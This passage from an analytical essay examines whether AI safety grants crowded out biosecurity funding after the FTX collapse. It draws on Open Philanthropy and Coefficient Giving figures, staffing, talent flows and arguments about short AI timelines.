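Biosecurity lost a larger share either way, but the investments account for most of the difference. Using the June figure of $20 million for AI would lower AI's loss to 22 percent and widen the gap again. These percentages cover only two funders. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $18.1 million across all causes in 2022. If its preferences then were similar to its preferences in 2025, counting it would reduce AI's loss more than biosecurity's.

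The Future Fund's $30 million was only 3 percent of the estimated $1 billion a year that all philanthropy gives to biosecurity. Its collapse posed little threat to vaccine researchers who could apply to Wellcome or CEPI, but it was more of a threat to people working on the worst engineered pandemics.

Both fields had expected to receive more than the Future Fund awarded. If the fund had given the $1 billion a year it had called possible, the June proportions would have provided about $230 million for biosecurity and $150 million for AI. Treating those sums as real money lost would be misleading, because much of FTX's apparent wealth was never available to give.

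AI funding recovered sooner than biosecurity funding. The Future Fund and Open Philanthropy together provided about $104 million for AI in 2022. Open Philanthropy alone exceeded that by more than 60 percent in 2024, although part of the increase comes from a broader official definition of AI safety. The two funders provided about $51 million for biosecurity in 2022, which Open Philanthropy did not exceed until it committed $65 million in 2025. Excluding the investments, however, lowers the 2022 biosecurity total to about $34 million, only slightly more than Open Philanthropy's $30 million in 2024.

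Other donors probably widened the gap between the two fields. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds grew by about $24 million in 2023. If it divided the increase as it divided its 2025 money, about $21 million went to AI and less than $2 million to biosecurity. Those amounts would have replaced roughly two-thirds of the Future Fund's money for AI but only about 6 percent of its money for biosecurity.

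AI safety recovered faster than biosecurity partly because of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on November 30, 2022, less than three weeks after FTX's bankruptcy. Policymakers and the public soon became much more interested in AI risk, and organizations that Open Philanthropy had supported for years were ready to advise them. Open Philanthropy's leaders concluded that the changes of 2022 and 2023, including this surge of interest, strengthened the case for spending on catastrophic risks.

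The effect on grants was delayed, though, and the large increase in AI money came only after Open Philanthropy had hired more staff. Biosecurity had no comparable boost in 2023, when COVID-19 was receding from public attention. Some of its slower recovery was therefore due to AI's good luck, and would have happened even if both fields had lost the same share of their money when FTX failed.

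## Whether AI crowded out biosecurity funding

There is little evidence that Open Philanthropy ever cut biosecurity grants to make room for AI, although AI safety grants recovered sooner from the FTX collapse and have since grown by many more dollars. The evidence is better that AI drew away people who could have worked on biosecurity, including some of Open Philanthropy's own staff for part of 2015.

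### Who makes the claim

People who say AI crowded out biosecurity mostly do so informally, in forum comments and interviews, and they seldom specify what biosecurity lost. One of the bluntest versions is a 2025 comment on Jacco's update of the effective altruism funding data. The commenter suspected that most of the money for long-term risks now went to AI, with "some breadcrumbs for pandemics" and almost nothing for other risks, and that the split had been more balanced before. The commenter also asked for figures.

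Jacco's reply comes closest to denying that AI crowded out biosecurity funding. After a quick look at Open Philanthropy's grants, Jacco wrote that AI was getting more money while other long-term risks were getting about as much as before. If so, the extra money for AI was either new or came from causes such as global health. Another reader found this hard to believe, because the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters had shrunk massively and two general research groups on catastrophic risk had also shrunk. But none of these groups specializes in pandemics, so their decline is weak evidence about biosecurity funding.

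People at Open Philanthropy have made related complaints about attention and talent. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs its biosecurity program, told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that effective altruists crowd toward whatever seems most important, like "five-year-olds herding to a soccer ball." His colleague Abbey, who funds training programs, wrote in *A call for biosecurity fieldbuilding* that biosecurity was probably neglected relative to AI safety "on the margin." Neither said that biosecurity had lost money to AI, and its neglect alone doesn't show that it did.

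### What crowding out means

AI safety crowded out biosecurity if biosecurity would have received more money had nobody funded AI safety, an alternative history that nobody can observe.

If a funder raises its AI safety budget from $50 million to $150 million and keeps biosecurity at $30 million, biosecurity's share of the combined budget falls from 37.5 percent (30/80) to 16.7 percent (30/180), even though its funding hasn't changed. Whether AI safety crowded out biosecurity depends on whether the funder would otherwise have spent any of the extra $100 million on biosecurity.

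| What would have happened without the extra AI grants | Biosecurity's budget in that case | AI's effect on biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| The funder saves the $100M or gives it to other causes | $30M | None |
| The funder gives 10% of it to biosecurity | $40M | $10M lost |
| The funder gives half of it to biosecurity | $80M | $50M lost |
| The funder cuts biosecurity, because AI was part of the reason to fund it | $20M | $10M gained |

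Biosecurity's actual share is 16.7 percent in every row. The loss also can't exceed the amount the field could have used. If biosecurity had only $15 million of further projects worth funding, giving it half of the extra money would have left $35 million unspent, so the loss would be $15 million.

AI could have crowded out some biosecurity funding even while the biosecurity budget grew. For example, if a tenth of the $183 million increase in AI commitments in 2025 would otherwise have gone to biosecurity, the field missed out on about $18 million in a year when its budget more than doubled.

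The comparison is with a history in which AI was still developed but nobody made AI safety grants. Language models would still have learned a lot of virology, and some donors would still have worried about it, so some of the money that AI brought to biosecurity might have come without those grants.

### Five ways it could have happened

AI could have reduced biosecurity funding in several ways, which call for different evidence.

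| How AI reduces biosecurity funding | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| A funder moves dollars within a fixed budget | It cuts biosecurity, or drops a planned increase, to pay for AI | It has money to spare, or raises both budgets without cutting anything else |
| AI takes up staff attention | Biosecurity work runs late because staff are busy with AI | The work stays on schedule, or similar work without any AI competition runs just as late |
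| AI projects raise the funding bar | Staff reject biosecurity proposals that would pass if AI projects were not in the ranking | The same proposals would fail anyway |
| AI draws people away | Funders have money but lack biosecurity projects, and people who chose AI would have started some | Good biosecurity projects have leaders but no money, or the people who chose AI would never have considered biosecurity |
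| Biosecurity grants narrow to AI-bio work | Funders turn away good projects unrelated to AI | Grants for other biosecurity work keep growing |

Several of these effects can happen at once, but we shouldn't add up the losses. If a project never started because its likely founder went into AI safety, a tight budget can't also have prevented it.

### Dollars within a fixed budget

Open Philanthropy's biosecurity budget has fluctuated, but it has not declined steadily as AI funding grew. Even the $30 million for 2024 was above the average for 2016 to 2023, and the total has risen sharply since. A comparison that starts in a year with a large grant to Johns Hopkins can make it look as if AI funding reduced biosecurity funding.

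Open Philanthropy was limited more by staff time than by money in 2016, and in 2018 it chose to hold more money in reserve, so an AI grant in those years mostly used money that would otherwise have stayed invested. This could still have reduced later biosecurity funding, but not by much. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, implied in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had about $20 billion in capital. Its AI grants up to the end of 2023, about $335 million, were less than 2 percent of that.

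If a funder ever chose between an AI grant and a biosecurity grant because it couldn't afford both, it was probably between late 2022 and 2024, when money was tightest. Open Philanthropy's available capital had fallen by about half, and FTX had collapsed. In *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape*, Todd (2024) summarized more than 25 conversations, mostly with senior people in the field. He reported that donors had less money while the number of AI safety projects to fund had "increased dramatically."

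The possible loss in those years is large relative to biosecurity's budget. If a tenth of the $168 million for AI in 2024 would otherwise have gone to biosecurity, then biosecurity lost about $17 million, more than half of what it received. But nobody has published evidence for that or any other fraction. AI grants in the public database also fell by more than a third in 2023, which weakens the case that AI was drawing money away from other causes that year.

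By 2025, a larger AI safety budget no longer had to mean a smaller one for biosecurity, because total giving was growing. Funding for each cause more than doubled that year, and in 2026 Coefficient Giving was also "significantly growing" its giving to global health and farm animal welfare. It was partly preparing for a possible wave of new donors, and wanted organizations in all these fields to be large enough to use the money. Good Ventures' money was still limited, and in October 2025 Open Philanthropy asked other donors to give to AI safety because it thought total funding was too low.

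### The September 2015 admission

The most direct evidence of crowding out concerns staff time. In March 2015 Open Philanthropy's top goal for catastrophic risks was to hire a biosecurity specialist, but its staff prioritized the Future of Life Institute's AI research competition when they got the chance to support it.

In September, six months after setting that goal, GiveWell wrote that "we see our progress as suboptimal in hindsight." Staff thought they could have spent less time on the AI grant and still recommended it, while making more progress on the biosecurity search. The grant, about $1.2 million, was also well below their $5 million threshold for a major grant.

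Funders rarely say so plainly that one cause delayed another, and Open Philanthropy had no obvious reason to invent the problem. In the same six months, its US policy team, which had no AI grant to investigate, hired Chloe Cockburn to lead work on criminal justice reform and recruited Lewis Bollard, subject to a visa, to lead work on farm animal welfare. These hires make it more likely that the AI grant held up the biosecurity search.

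The science team's experience is evidence against crowding out. It had no AI grant either, but it expected to miss its goals for the year and had not yet made an offer in its own search for a full-time adviser. Some specialist jobs are hard to fill, so the biosecurity search might have run late anyway.

The AI grant probably had a modest effect on biosecurity grantmaking. Jaime Yassif started as program officer in mid-2016. If the AI grant delayed her arrival by six months, and she would have made grants at the 2016 rate of about $21 million a year, the delay held up roughly $10 million in biosecurity grants, most of which Open Philanthropy would still have made later. The true figure is probably lower, because the search for a program officer had other difficulties and a single $16 million grant accounts for most of the 2016 total.

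There is no similar admission from later years, not even about the much larger shift of senior staff to AI in 2016.

The problem could return because of differences in grant size. In a discussion of nuclear security, Todd pointed out that small grants in a new field take staff time that could go to larger grants elsewhere. By the same reasoning, a funder short of staff might prefer a $70 million AI grant to several small biosecurity grants. Biosecurity is partly protected because it has its own grantmaking team, and time the team saves doesn't automatically go to AI.

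Coefficient Giving's work on AI may even have saved its biosecurity staff time. By 2026 one person led its work on both causes, and the organization had shortened its investigations to keep up with AI. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides its investigator. Staff once approved $10 million for an institute to interest mathematicians in AI safety 12 days after the first conversation. If biosecurity grants go through the same simpler process, the biosecurity team can make more of them without hiring anyone.

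### A higher funding bar

AI can also crowd out biosecurity funding even if no one decides to cut it. Suppose a funder has $100 million and finds $40 million of excellent biosecurity projects and $40 million of good ones. It can fund them all and have $20 million left. Then it finds $60 million of AI projects that are better than the good biosecurity projects but worse than the excellent ones. The excellent biosecurity projects and the AI projects use up the $100 million, and the good biosecurity projects get nothing. The funder would need $140 million to pay for all three groups.

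Open Philanthropy's situation after FTX resembled this example, since it had less capital and ranked AI and biosecurity grants in one list. Expensive projects such as stockpiles of protective equipment were most at risk of being crowded out, because they would have to compete with AI grants that needed much less money. But Open Philanthropy never published the ranking, so we can't remove the AI projects and see which biosecurity projects would have been funded without them.

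Nuclear security fared worse than biosecurity after the Future Fund collapsed. The fund had planned to give nuclear security about $10 million a year, according to *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*. After the collapse, Open Philanthropy raised its funding bar and concentrated on AI safety and biosecurity, so it did not fill the gap. Longview Philanthropy had hired Carl Robichaud, an experienced grantmaker, to work on nuclear security, but was left with only about $500,000 to give in 2023. When Open Philanthropy had to choose among catastrophic risks, it kept biosecurity, although individual biosecurity projects could still have lost funding to AI projects.

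After its open call for biosecurity projects closed in May 2026, Coefficient Giving said it would consider later proposals but would have "a high bar" for them and would not answer every one. This seems to reflect a shortage of time as much as of money. The head of its AI and biosecurity work also expected to keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on the most important bets.

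Even if the bar did crowd out some biosecurity grants, the funding decisions weren't necessarily wrong, since a funder may do more good by passing over a good respirator project for a better AI project.

### People and projects

The best argument that AI crowded out biosecurity funding is about people. Snyder-Beattie told 80,000 Hours that his team made very few grants by reading applications. For the vast majority, staff did roughly the first 5 percent of a project themselves to understand it, got to know the people in the field, and then recruited somebody to do the rest. A program that works this way can't spend much faster than it finds people to run projects.

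His team made a similar point in the announcement of its 2026 call, *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity projects* (cwbakerlee, 2026), which said that people with exciting proposals were "often too slow to ask for funding." If money were the main limit, we would expect many good applicants and a funder struggling to choose among them.

Others in the field agree. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* estimates that about 160 people work full-time on the worst biological risks and says that "the primary constraint at the moment is people." Its author helps run student groups at the Centre for Effective Altruism but wrote in a personal capacity. All of these people were trying to recruit, and they share many of the same contacts, so their statements aren't independent findings. Still, an organization short of money would have little reason to tell applicants it was short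 of people.

To show that AI caused a shortage of people in biosecurity, we would need to know what AI safety workers would have done otherwise.

Some would plausibly have chosen biosecurity, because many of the jobs don't require a biologist. Snyder-Beattie studied economics, and half of his team had no background in biology. He was looking for people who could run organizations, manage manufacturing and plan deliveries. People with these general skills can also work in AI policy or run an AI safety organization. The pull toward AI seemed strong enough that Ajeya Cotra, who worked on AI herself, advised many of them to switch to biosecurity.

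Snyder-Beattie recalled that when he worked at an Oxford institute on existential risk, before AI safety had much money, everyone was focused on AI and very few people on biosecurity. Interest in the subject must therefore explain part of AI's pull, so cutting AI grants would not have sent all of those people to biosecurity.

There is some evidence that people and organizations have moved toward AI. Todd attributed the growth of AI safety partly to newcomers and partly to "a reallocation of effort," such as the research group Rethink Priorities starting a think tank on AI policy. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* noted that many groups the Survival and Flourishing Fund had previously supported had turned mainly to AI in the previous year or two. But neither source shows how many of these people and groups left biosecurity. Some may have come from nuclear policy or general research on catastrophic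 risks, and the newcomers may have arrived only because of AI.

People have also moved from AI safety to biosecurity. The person leading the work on protective equipment in 2025 had trained as a mechanical engineer, gone into AI safety and briefly run METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Biosecurity seems to have gained a leader through AI safety, though she might have come to biosecurity anyway.

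Secrecy is a competing explanation for the shortage. Biosecurity specialists worry about information hazards, meaning facts or ideas that could help someone cause harm, so they can't always publish the details of a threat to attract recruits, whereas AI safety researchers often do. Abbey encouraged training programs to focus on defenses, partly because these are less likely to help an attacker, and advised organizers to consult the biosecurity team before taking on riskier work. Secrecy would have slowed recruitment even without competition from AI.

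Training programs have been scarce as well. Abbey could at first name only one organization that ran programs exclusively for biosecurity, the Cambridge Biosecurity Hub. One reader replied that biosecurity training had been "extremely neglected for a long time." Funders may have been too busy building AI programs to build biosecurity ones, or they may have started on biosecurity later, and the shortage alone doesn't show which.

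Snyder-Beattie wanted to hire grantmakers who could each direct tens of millions of dollars. If AI had drawn away two people who would each have directed $10 million to biosecurity in 2025, the field would have lost $20 million, nearly a third of what Open Philanthropy committed to it that year. That would be true only if there were enough good projects for them to fund, which is doubtful because so many projects also lacked leaders.

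### Grants that narrow to AI and biology

AI could also change what biosecurity money is spent on without changing the total. In 2024 Todd guessed that more than 60 percent of effective altruism's resources for catastrophic risks went to AI safety or to problems that follow from AI. His impression was that even people working on biological risks were "pretty focused" on the overlap with AI. He was most interested in AI himself, and he said it would be better to hear from more people in biosecurity.

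Biosecurity training seems to have narrowed toward AI. Abbey found a handful of programs on AI and biology but little teaching about the physical and medical defenses in Snyder-Beattie's plan. Some smaller funders have narrowed too. The Transformative AI Fund, for instance, supports biosecurity only where it overlaps with AI. Researchers trying to improve air filters have fewer places to apply for funding than those testing whether chatbots can help make a virus.

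Coefficient Giving's biosecurity program has stayed broader than AI-related work, since only one of the four categories in its 2026 call for proposals focused on the overlap with AI. Finding out whether AI-related work has displaced other biosecurity work would require sorting several years of grants by subject and reviewing rejected proposals, which are not public.

Concern about AI can also increase spending on general biosecurity, not just on AI-bio research. Snyder-Beattie wanted to put his plan in place within about two and a half years, possibly because AI might soon make biological weapons easier to develop. He thought even a 10 percent chance of this was reason enough to hurry. A grant for respirators made for this reason would still be general biosecurity spending, because respirators work the same way whether or not the attacker had help from AI.

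### The money AI may have brought to biosecurity

The case that AI helped biosecurity begins with evidence that AI was making biological attacks easier. In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 reached the company's "High" risk threshold for biological and chemical misuse. Open Philanthropy cited a survey in which specialists and expert forecasters estimated that the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic would be five times as high by 2028 if an AI system matched top virologists on certain troubleshooting tests. Within months of the survey, leading models had some of those abilities.

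This kind of danger was one reason Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team sped up its spending in 2026. The table lists the main sums that biosecurity may have received because of AI or that grant records list under AI.

| Source | Amount | Connection to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in Coefficient Giving's biosecurity commitments, 2025 to about September 2026 | At least $85M | AI was one of several reasons |
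| Open Philanthropy's AI benchmarks, 2024 | At most $25M | Only some tested biological abilities, and the AI program paid |
| OpenAI Foundation grant to SecureBio | $17.2M | An AI company's wealth paid for pathogen detection |
| Hewlett Foundation grant | $3.4M | The research is about AI and biology |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's support for a British laboratory | Up to £200M | Credits and model access, not cash |

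Not all of this money can be attributed to AI. Coefficient Giving's $85 million increase also reflected its worries about mirror bacteria and other advances in biotechnology. The OpenAI Foundation's grant is one of the clearest cases of AI money funding general biosecurity, because it went to ordinary pathogen detection.

Some of this money would also have come without any AI safety grants. Donors who saw a chatbot answer difficult virology questions might have become worried on their own. AI safety grants deserve credit only where they helped produce the evidence or persuade the donors, as they did in some cases. Open Philanthropy supported LAB-Bench, a set of biology tests that developers use to check models for biological risks before release, and its AI program paid for SecureBio's $37,000 virology study. The second grant was tiny, but a result that changes how governments and donors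 see a risk can have a large effect.

If half of the $85 million increase depended on evidence that AI safety grants had paid for, biosecurity would have gained about $42 million from those grants. Coefficient Giving expected its AI commitments to grow by about $650 million in 2026. The gain would offset any losses as long as less than about 7 cents of each additional AI dollar would otherwise have gone to biosecurity. If the figure was 10 cents, biosecurity would have lost more than $20 million overall. This estimate slightly understates biosecurity's growth, because the biosecurity total stops in about September while the AI total covers the whole year. Even so, a fairly small change in the assumptions can turn a gain into a loss.

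AI may bring more donors to biosecurity. A reader of the biosecurity recruiting post recommended a new funder from Geoff Ralston, a former president of the startup program Y Combinator. The reader said the funder was particularly interested in supporting more biosecurity work but did not give an amount.

### Whether global health paid instead

If AI funding did grow at another cause's expense, that cause could have been global health rather than biosecurity. The first version of the 2025 funding update suggested that a "squeeze" on global health to support AI and other long-term causes was starting to take effect.

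That conclusion depended heavily on incomplete data for 2025. GiveWell's grant records seemed complete only through June, so Jacco doubled the first-half total to estimate the full year. A reader pointed out that GiveWell expected to grant about $350 million that year, about $155 million more than the estimate. Doubling can easily give too low a total because charities don't make grants at an even pace, and a few large awards may come in the second half.

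Jacco's later, fuller figures suggested that GiveWell had maintained its funding, although that funding was growing more slowly than effective altruist funding overall. A reader who compared 2022 with 2024 in the original data found that global health grants had fallen by 9 percent, while grants for long-term risks had fallen by 13 percent and those for farm animal welfare by 23 percent. This also fits poorly with the idea of a squeeze on global health funding.

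Global health funding could still have grown faster without AI, for the same reason as biosecurity funding. But Open Philanthropy's worldview buckets gave global health some protection from competition with AI, which biosecurity lacked, and by 2026 Coefficient Giving was increasing the global health budget as well.

### Short timelines as a reason to drop other causes

Some people in effective altruism argue that if transformative AI is only a few years away, work on almost anything else is pointless. A donor who believed this would stop funding biosecurity even if there was plenty of money for both.

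The argument takes three forms. The optimistic one is that a well-behaved AI will soon solve our other problems, and the pessimistic one is that those problems won't matter because a badly behaved AI will kill everyone. The third is that AI will change the world so much that it is better to save money now and make new plans afterward.

The usual reply to the optimists is that biosecurity depends on more than intelligence. An AI might quickly design a better respirator, but people would still need to manufacture and store millions of them and persuade governments to buy them. The pessimists' argument depends on how likely disaster is, because biosecurity keeps its value if AI doesn't destroy humanity. Waiting to fund biosecurity also risks losing specialists, who leave a field when funding stops. The prospect of sudden change in AI would also be a strange reason to prefer AI safety, since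 such a change could make much of today's safety research obsolete.

Short timelines do reduce the value of slow projects. Suppose transformative AI has the same chance of arriving each year, with even odds that it arrives within m years, and that its arrival makes a biosecurity project useless. The chance that a project taking t years finishes in time is:

0.5^(t/m)

If m is five years, a 20-year program to develop a new technology has a 6 percent chance of finishing in time, while Snyder-Beattie's two-and-a-half-year plan has a 71 percent chance. So a donor who expects AI soon has a reason to choose faster biosecurity projects, but a much weaker reason to abandon the field.

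Biosecurity is also unusual among the other causes because AI can make it more valuable. If a lack of knowledge is the main thing stopping an attacker, and AI provides that knowledge, controls on DNA orders and other materials matter more.

Coefficient Giving has not acted as if it accepts the argument for dropping other causes. Its biosecurity budget kept growing even though the head of its AI and biosecurity work wrote in 2026 that rapid progress had led them to expect transformative AI sooner, possibly within a few years.
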